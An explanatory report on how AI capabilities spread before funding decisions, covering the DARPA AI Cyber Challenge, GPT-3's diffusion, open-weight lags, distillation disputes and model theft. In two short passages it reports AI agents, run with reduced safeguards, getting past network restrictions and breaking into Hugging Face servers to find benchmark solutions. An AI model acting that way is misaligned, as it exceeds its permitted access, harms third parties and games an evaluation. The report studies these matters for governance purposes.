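# Assessing how AI capabilities will spread before they are developed or funded

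## What is a diffusion assessment, and what decision is it for?

A diffusion assessment is a written analysis of who else will obtain a new AI capability, how, when and with what effect. Analysts complete it before anyone agrees to fund or build the capability, because the people who pay for an AI system often do not keep it to themselves for long. Others copy or steal it, buy access to it, download it once the developer publishes it, or build something equivalent on their own.

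A funder might have to decide whether to pay for an AI agent (a program built around a language model that carries out a task step by step, largely unsupervised) that finds security flaws in software. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, faced a similar decision before it opened its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and its system searched open-source code for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of those. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA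 announced that all seven systems would become open-source software, and four teams published theirs the same day.

Before paying, such a funder would want to know:

- Who else could obtain the agent? Hospitals and volunteer maintainers of free software could, and so could extortion gangs and foreign intelligence services.
- By which route? In DARPA's case mainly by download, since DARPA wanted the systems in wide use. A closed system might get out through theft instead.
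- How soon would each of them have it, and would they have had something like it anyway?
- What would they do with it? The same list of flaws serves an owner who wants to repair them and an intruder who gets there before the repair.

### Terms

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it, whether the result is good or bad. Proliferation is the narrower case in which a capability that can do serious harm spreads to actors likely to misuse or mishandle it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make roughly the same distinction, writing that capabilities in general diffuse and dangerous ones proliferate. Other writers use "proliferation" differently. EA Forum's *Proliferation* links the word to weapons and the means of producing them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* reserves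 it for the rapid spread of advanced models through free access, leaks or theft. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, applies it to a general shift towards small, open and hard-to-detect models, including its benefits.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are publicly available.

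Lag is the time between the first actor having a capability and a given other actor having it. It varies by actor and by task. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts timing for each actor when it can use an adequate substitute for the specific capability, and points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Governments can use only part of the lag to prepare. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of protective measures depends on the interval between a laboratory disclosing a capability to governments and malicious or irresponsible actors obtaining it, so each month a laboratory delays disclosure leaves governments one month less to prepare.

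The counterfactual effect of an investment is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. In May 2026 Hadrian, a Dutch security firm, released OpenHack, a free toolkit that guides ordinary AI coding assistants through a search for software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) quotes Hadrian's chief executive, who is describing his own company's product, as saying that security teams "don't need Mythos", a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, to find critical vulnerabilities. Suppose Hadrian worked independently of the DARPA contest and OpenHack is about as good as the finalists' systems, though nobody seems to have compared them. Then if DARPA had refused to pay, free flaw-finding agents would have been delayed by nine months at most.

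Commey puts the same idea into a formula for the case where a developer releases a model. Suppose that actor *i*, shut out of the model, finds a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λᵢt). Releasing the model now therefore raises the actor's expected capability at that date by

qᵢ · e^(−λᵢt),

where qᵢ is how useful the capability is to that actor. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At two years, release then adds about 15% of the full usefulness for the adversaries and about 25% for the defenders. For an opportunistic attacker with no other source, λᵢ is close to zero and release adds nearly everything. The rates are assumptions, and Commey is clear that the formula does not settle whether to release, since that also depends on what each group does with what it gains.

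### Benefit and danger in the same event

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he, a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. More than 40,000 WordPress sites used the add-on that contained it. Otto reported the flaw, so the owners of those sites benefited from his access to the tools. A thief could have used the same models to find the flaw just as quickly and attack those sites.

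Funding only defensive work would not remove the danger, because defensive and offensive work overlap too much. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classes 60 of 113 security applications of AI agents as directly offensive or broadly dual use, meaning useful for both harm and good. But the benefits are large, and they go disproportionately to people who have little now. DARPA compares its cost of $152 per task with bug bounties, the rewards that software owners pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A health ministry in a poor country that could not afford these rewards can run a free AI agent on its own systems.

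Whether attack or defence gains more is partly an empirical question, and the best recent measurements are mixed. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems paired tasks, to exploit a flaw and to repair it, in five software environments for which no flaw-specific fix was public. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. On a separate set of 209 published flaws, an agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and one running Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but that gap could be chance, and compared with GPT-5.5 it came from weaker attacks, not better repairs. Some repairs also failed later, with another exploit working in 92 of 524 test intervals after the original one had stopped working. These results cover only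 AI systems acting alone. In a Washington University interview (WashU, 2026), an expert makes the case for defenders, arguing that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, and that defenders have direct access to their own code and can use the same tools to patch at scale.

AI can also harm defenders when no one is attacking them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that the maintainers of cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated security reports had overwhelmed them. An assessment therefore needs to cover whether defenders have the staff to use a capability, as well as whether they will have access to it.

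### From funding to release

An AI capability passes through several decisions on its way to the public, and each leaves less to change than the one before.

| Decision | Still open to change | No longer open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Whether the work happens, its aim, the security conditions, who may hold and publish the results | Rival projects and public knowledge |
| Start of training | Training data, scale, protection of the weights, whether to finish | The commitment of money and staff |
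| Internal use | Which staff use the model and for what; whether to delete it | The weights exist, and a thief can take them |
| Limited access | The list of users, filters, monitoring, withdrawal | Whatever users have already learned or copied |
| General release | On a hosted service, filters and withdrawal; with open weights, almost nothing | With open weights, every copy |

The rules of the DARPA contest illustrate how much a funder can shape at the first of these points. In its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, teams wrote exploits against one another as well as defensive patches. For the new contest, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the organisers stopped having teams attack each other and favoured repair in the scoring: a working patch earned between three and six points, and an input that only proved the flaw existed earned one or two. Competitors built their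 systems around that scale, so a funder that wanted to change it a year later would have been asking seven teams to redesign.

Training matters because it changes what an outsider has to pay for a capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished one is vastly cheaper, so many more actors can afford to misuse such a model than to make one. Until training ends, an outsider who wants the capability has to pay for most of it again. Afterwards, the trained model is a file, and an outsider who gets a copy avoids the cost of training.

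Internal use keeps the number of users small, but it can cause harm before a capability spreads. Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards got past network restrictions and compromised servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the solutions to a benchmark.

A developer may limit access to a model to give defenders a head start. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview to large finance and technology companies through Project Glasswing. Commey argues that the head start helps only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute or the model is generally released, whichever comes first. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* suggests that access to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber may be limited less by caution than by the computing capacity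 needed to serve them. If so, access will widen as hardware improves, whether or not defenders are ready. Limits on access to a model's weights can also fail quickly. According to CFG, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA on public sites within a week of its release to approved researchers in February 2023.

General release covers two separate decisions, whether to sell access to a hosted model and whether to publish its weights. A developer that sells access can still tighten filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, stresses that a developer that publishes weights gives up all of these controls, since anyone can copy, modify and redistribute the model where the developer can't monitor it.

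### Capability tests and release decisions

A diffusion assessment differs from the dangerous-capability tests that developers already run, though people sometimes mistake those tests for an analysis of spread. A capability test measures what a finished model can do, through automated tasks, experts who try to get harmful help from it, or trials that compare people working with and without it. A result of 201 successful attacks out of 209, for example, is not enough to work out who will be running such a system in two years. A diffusion assessment has no finished model to test, so assessors start from a forecast of the capability and put most of their effort into studying the people who would acquire it.

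Zhang argues that nobody can interpret or compare test results properly unless the testers have stated beforehand which attacker they have in mind, and proposes describing that attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A diffusion assessment requires the same description, but earlier and for well-meaning recipients too.

A release decision comes after the capability exists. It is usually based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting before publishing its weights in August 2025, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Commey compares four release policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights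 with minimal safeguards. Commey's model assumes that a laboratory already has the system, so the comparison leaves out the option of not building it.

This changes the calculation as well as the options. In Commey's model, λᵢ is the sum of separate rates, one for each route by which an actor might get a substitute. Some of those routes run through the first developer: theft, leaks, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires part of the other's ability. If nobody builds the original, nobody can steal, leak or distil it, and only the routes through other developers remain. An analyst can therefore take the rates as given when assessing a release, but not when assessing a funding decision, because that decision changes them.

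### Scope and authorship

A project-level assessment covers one grant, model, training run or facility, while a programme-level assessment covers a line of research or investment that contains many projects. In the DARPA case, a project-level assessment might cover Buttercup, the security firm Trail of Bits's system, and a programme-level assessment might cover the entire contest.

Each would catch things that the other misses. Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to work with mid-priced language models and avoided the most powerful ones, so a future user would not need access to a restricted frontier model. An assessor would have to look at that one project to notice it. On the other hand, an assessor who looked only at Buttercup could fairly conclude that its publication adds little, given that six comparable systems are coming out as well. The same reasoning would clear each of the other six,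 and nobody would have examined the effect of publishing all seven together with the contest's challenges and data. (Funders can combine the levels, an arrangement called tiering.)

The developer, the funder or a government could write the assessment. The developer knows the design, the cost of reproducing it, the state of its own security and any unpublished methods. Pilz and colleagues regard this advantage as a reason to involve frontier developers in studying proliferation. But the developer knows less about rivals and hostile groups, and it has a stake in the answer. Commey writes a private laboratory's objective as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. When χ is below one, the laboratory can prefer a policy that is worse for everyone else.

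A funder has information about many projects. It has read the proposals it turned down, and in DARPA's contest the organisers held the complete record of results and execution traces for all seven finalists. It can also set conditions while the applicant still needs the money, though it usually understands each design less well than its designers do. A government may have intelligence about who is trying to acquire such tools, and it can compel companies to share information, but Pilz and colleagues expect that it would need access to the advanced models to assess proliferation thoroughly. These roles can overlap or be divided. DARPA was both funder and government agency, while the developer's knowledge was divided between the teams that built the agents and the companies whose language models the agents ran on, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

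## By what routes does an AI capability spread?

An AI capability can reach a new actor in seven main ways. The actor can learn the methods, either from publications or by hiring people who know them. It can see that the capability works and set out to build it, or wait until training becomes cheap enough. It can also download the weights, train its own model on the original's outputs, obtain the weights through theft or a leak, or simply use the product. An assessor has to consider these routes separately because they give the recipient different things and because the first developer controls some of them but has almost no control over others.

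### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, is a useful case because Ben Cottier reconstructed its spread in detail in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", roughly meaning text-predicting models of the same general design, trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell short of GPT-3, but he included them because they seemed to be failed attempts at such a model. For each model he estimated the date, computing cost and team size, and recorded what the developers had published. He also interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models.

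DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months, though it published nothing about it for another year. Deliberate attempts to copy GPT-3 took longer. Meta succeeded in May 2022, after 23 months, with OPT-175B, which scored about 2% worse on average. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried and failed. Cottier put Meta's total computing cost at about $6 million, compared with $49 million for OpenAI, and its core team at 11 people, compared with 25. Meta had better chips, and it could use methods and software that others had published since 2020.

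The main obstacle was the cost of compute, the computing power used for training, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train a model of that size. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included one.

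Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, ranks three things that sped up the spread of large language models: publicity about GPT-3, donated compute, and free software for training large models, in that order. The donated compute should interest funders because it removed the biggest obstacle for groups that could not have paid. Cottier describes how CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted its hardware tested, let EleutherAI train GPT-NeoX-20B for free. French research agencies gave €3 million to train BLOOM, whose weights anyone could then download.

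Cottier's findings are dated and rough. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, his estimates often span a factor of ten, and he studied only one kind of model. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered yet. Distillation, which was not among the four mechanisms he examined, had become a subject of dispute between the American and Chinese governments by 2026. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was free to download. American customers now use open-weight Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, as a cheaper alternative to American frontier models. But he also gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less, and that forecast looks right so far. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about the model's architecture, data or algorithms.

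### Published methods and moving staff

Readers of a publication learn how to build something, but they still need compute, data and engineers. A single disclosure tends to save them only a little compute or time. Cottier estimated that publishing all the settings of a GPT-3-like training run would save another developer about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings, which probably saved it a month. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more engineers, by about two weeks.

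Small savings add up, though, and they can come from others besides the first developer. OpenAI did not release its training software for GPT-3. But NVIDIA, which makes the chips, had first published its own training code, Megatron-LM, in 2019, and researchers used it in 2021 to work out how to train large language models efficiently. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all built on that code. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which other people's tools, datasets and smaller models gradually supply what the developer of a closed model has not released. An assessor who looked only at what an applicant planned to publish would miss most of these contributions.

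Now that frontier developers publish less, Pilz and colleagues expect improvements in training efficiency to spread mainly through employees who change companies. A few people may be enough. Cottier estimated that an organisation with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had two years' relevant experience between them. With $2 million, it could not have afforded many mistakes, so it would have needed talent and hardware that only three to seven laboratories in the world had.

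A developer can slow this route by delaying publication. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. But a developer can't take back what people have learned from a published paper, and former employees still remember which methods worked.

### The demonstration that something is possible

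Sometimes all that spreads is the knowledge that an approach works. This can change an actor's plans if it has the means to follow up, but is otherwise useless. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the necessary engineers, data and compute, but according to Cottier, they weren't convinced that much larger language models would be worth building.

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work on language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. The evidence is thin. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had already started to scale up language models and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from the effects of insider knowledge and the excitement that followed.

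Excitement about GPT-3 surged when people with access to OpenAI's service began posting examples of what it could do on Twitter, not when the paper came out. So a developer that publishes no technical details can still prompt others to imitate its model by letting people use it. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide the model's existence, which is difficult to do for long. One journalist appears to have alluded to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or to early work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. A public grant or licence may send a similar signal before there is a product to demonstrate.

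### Falling training costs

Some actors do not need to learn anything from the first developer, because they can wait until they can afford to train a comparable model themselves. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of this process. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The hardware available at the time converts the money into a number of operations, fₕ(i), and the algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p*:

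p = fₐ(fₕ(i)) = F(i).

Performance here is a directly measurable quantity, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. Pilz and colleagues call F compute efficiency. Chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms improve, so the same sum i buys more performance each year: Fₜ₊₁(i) > Fₜ(i).

This lowers the price of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which is the performance effect. It benefits everyone, including whoever was already ahead.

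An invented example shows how the effects work together. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the price halves every year. A laboratory that spends $1 billion has it now. A company that can spend $50 million gets it in a little over four years, and a university group with $1 million gets it in about ten. By the time the company has it, the laboratory's $1 billion buys what $20 billion would have bought at the start, so the laboratory has capabilities that the company still lacks. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead even as each capability spreads.

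Who could build the capability independently then depends partly on budgets. The model also implies that refusing to fund a project doesn't stop a capability from spreading this way, because the price keeps falling as long as anyone is improving chips and algorithms. The funding decision matters more if the project would itself produce cheaper training methods that would spread to others. Kembery raises the less direct possibility of a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models might help automate AI research and so reduce the compute that developers behind the frontier need.

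The performance effect may also help defenders. If the leader still has a better model when a dangerous capability reaches others, it can use that model to find and repair software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Whether this works depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker one.

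I expect this model to give assessors an order of arrival but not dates, because Pilz and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations and did not estimate the slopes. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but a capability such as writing working code can appear abruptly. An assessor may therefore not know what level of performance a dangerous capability requires, and without knowing that level cannot track the price of reaching it.

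Pilz and colleagues also made three simplifying assumptions, and they discuss what happens when each one fails. They assumed that budgets stay constant, but the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. They assumed that everyone benefits equally from new methods, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret, which widens the gap further. Finally, they assumed that actors can use only the models they train themselves, but open weights, distillation, theft and ordinary access let actors benefit from models that others trained, which narrows the gap and sometimes closes it.

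The leader can also lose its advantage when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra money now buys almost no improvement and everyone else has caught up. If a dangerous capability had a similar ceiling, the leader would have no better model with which to defend against it. The biggest spender also doesn't always develop a capability first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did. Biological tools of that kind could have dangerous uses, and an assessor who watched only the largest training budgets could overlook them. Kembery similarly argues that regulation that applies only above a certain amount of training compute will not cover a small model with dangerous abilities.

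### Open release of weights

Publishing the weights transfers the finished model. The recipient still needs hardware and some skill to run it, but much less of both than training requires. Cottier estimated that, at 2022 prices, running one copy of BLOOM for a day would take about $240 of compute and generate 150 million English words. He thought one very good computer science graduate could do the job with three months to prepare. He estimated that producing text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in salaries. Even the largest deployment he thought viable would have cost only about a fifth as much as developing the model.

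Releasing a model quickly changes who has its capabilities. Before OPT-175B, an organisation that wanted its own GPT-3-like model had to build one, and few could. Meta then offered the weights to researchers who applied, and Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible. By comparison, the core teams that built the models for which he had figures totalled 73 people.

Screening applicants, as Meta did, slows the spread only while every recipient keeps the weights private, and the weights of Meta's later LLaMA model leaked. Nobody can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. A developer that keeps its weights private also cannot control what its competitors publish. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but by September 2022 anyone could download BLOOM or GLM-130B, a similar model from Tsinghua University.

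### Distillation through paid access

Anyone who can use a model can save its answers and train another model on them. The new model acquires only selected skills, and its developer still needs a base model, compute and people who can pick out good examples. The number of examples can be small. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model.

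Much distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil models on a large scale and against the developer's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and thought the laboratories mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and tool use. It reports that when it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24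 hours. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies the same month, in a memo that Mahmood describes in written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives.

The US government followed on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory accusing six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation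 the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Its Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Beijing had made a counter-accusation in July, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

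Chinese developers clearly train models on the outputs of American models, since Reuters found descriptions of it in their own papers and company documents. The figures for fraudulent accounts have much weaker support because they come from Anthropic's internal records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

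The weakest claim is that distillation explains much of China's recent progress. Counting exchanges doesn't show how good MiniMax's model would have been without them. When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). An assessor needs to know how much distillation contributed, because that determines how much of a rival's capability depends on the first developer having built the original.

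A developer can make distillation harder by verifying customers, looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing warnings with other companies and making its outputs less useful for training. Refusing to sell in a country is not enough by itself. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but it says the laboratories got access through resellers. Closing an account prevents it from being used to collect more answers, but those already collected remain usable. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the distilled model's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can use the skills copied from the closed model.

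### Theft and leaks

A thief who copies a model's weights, like someone who downloads an open model, still needs the hardware and staff to run it. Theft is therefore most useful to competitors, states and major terrorist groups, the actors Pilz and colleagues expect to attempt it. An individual with a stolen frontier model might not be able to afford to use it much, but could post it online for others.

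The short list of publicly known model thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare, because victims have reasons to keep quiet. Cottier looked for examples in 2022. He quotes Nova DasSarma, a security specialist, who could not think of a stolen model offhand and added that any victim might have hushed it up. The only example another expert offered him was an exercise in which Microsoft's own security team used phishing, or deceptive messages, to steal a model.

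AI systems can now be the intruders too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose business includes storing models. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by limiting who can reach the weights and how many copies exist, and by protecting training code and unpublished methods. But the developer cannot undo a theft, and may not find out about one until somebody uses the model.

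### Ordinary access to the product

Most people obtain an AI capability by opening an account. They can use the model but don't get a copy of it, and they need little besides money. In Cottier's 2022 comparison, generating 150 million words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service and $240 by running BLOOM independently, but OpenAI's service required almost no expertise. A small clinic or a petty criminal may care more about that convenience than about the price.

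The first developer has more control over hosted access than over any other route because it runs the service. Pilz and colleagues describe this kind of access as reversible, which is true of future use, but closing a customer's account doesn't take away a software flaw they have already found or a program they have already written with the model. Hosted access can also start the other routes, as it did when GPT-3's users showed publicly what it could do and when laboratories collected Claude's answers. Assessors should therefore not assume that a capability will stay with the developer if the weights are kept private.

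| Route | Speed | Can anyone reverse it? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Months to years, since the recipient still has to build the model | No | The authors, and anyone who publishes similar work |
| Moving staff | The knowledge arrives with the employee; building takes longer | No | The employee and both employers |
| Demonstration | Immediate, but useful only to actors with the means to build | No | The first developer, while it can keep the model secret |
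| Falling training costs | Years for actors with small budgets | No, though limits on access to compute can slow it | Chip makers, researchers everywhere and governments |
| Open weights | The same day | No | Whoever publishes an adequate model |
| Distillation | Collection can begin within a day of release; training takes longer | The developer can close accounts but can't recover the answers | The developer and resellers, in part; the recipient decides what to do with the answers |
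| Theft or leak | As soon as someone copies the weights | No, and the developer may not notice | The developer, through its security, and anyone who holds a copy |
| Ordinary access | Immediate | Yes for future use, no for what users have already made or learned | The developer |

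## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and can this be forecast?

Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones after about three to ten months, depending on who measures and what they test. Spread through theft or cheaper training is harder to time. Victims of theft rarely publish dates, and estimates of how quickly training gets cheaper differ so much that a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget might catch up in one year or in more than six. These numbers can still help an assessor, partly because when capabilities spread quickly by one route, the slower routes often don't matter.

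### Measured lags

To measure a lag, analysts need a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark won't do, because the best models soon score close to 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that one can compare two models that never took the same test.

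Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch's Edwards and Emberson used it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch analysis found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

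The lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better". Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from resampled scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The true gap may also be larger, according to Epoch, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

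*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the private coding benchmark WeirdML, compares how far open models lag behind closed ones on public and private tests. The team measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing the same, which gave about 110 lags across 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The team suspects that developers of open models train towards the public tests. But the private figure could be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well, and because OpenAI had access to one of the private benchmarks. The selection of lags also involves a good deal of judgement, since the team had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which to accept and overruled it in several cases.

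*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to break into. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the main network than a closed model released seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

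Two smaller measurements fall at opposite ends of the range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of benchmarks, and finds GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

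| Measurement | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
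| AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 |

The measurements differ in the direction of change as well as the size. The lag Epoch measures has grown slightly, the WeirdML team finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025, and AISI finds that it has narrowed for hacking. All three could be right, since they tested different skills, but an assessor has no good basis for extending any of these trends. Individual lags can also be longer than the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which relies on WeirdML scores, reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

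A more basic difficulty is that all of these lags are backward-looking. Each is the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, whereas a funder wants to know when others will match today's best model, or one that doesn't exist yet. Past lags are a guide to that only if the lag is stable. AISI says that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has ever seen. It warns against using its estimate of four to seven months to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, or applying it to other capabilities. A later joint test with CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

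### What a benchmark lag leaves out

A group with a model that matches a leading model's score may still be unable to do what the leading model's best users can. The attack on AISI's main simulated network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. A criminal group with a good hacker could perhaps get past the point where the model stalled, but a group without one could not, so two groups that download the model on the same day can acquire very different capabilities.

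Both good and bad uses also depend on organisation and equipment. A hospital that downloads an AI agent to find software flaws needs someone to check the results, permission to change its systems and a way to install fixes without interrupting care. In biology, an actor may need a laboratory and materials that no model can supply. Benchmark scores also don't measure intent, such as who wants to attack a hospital.

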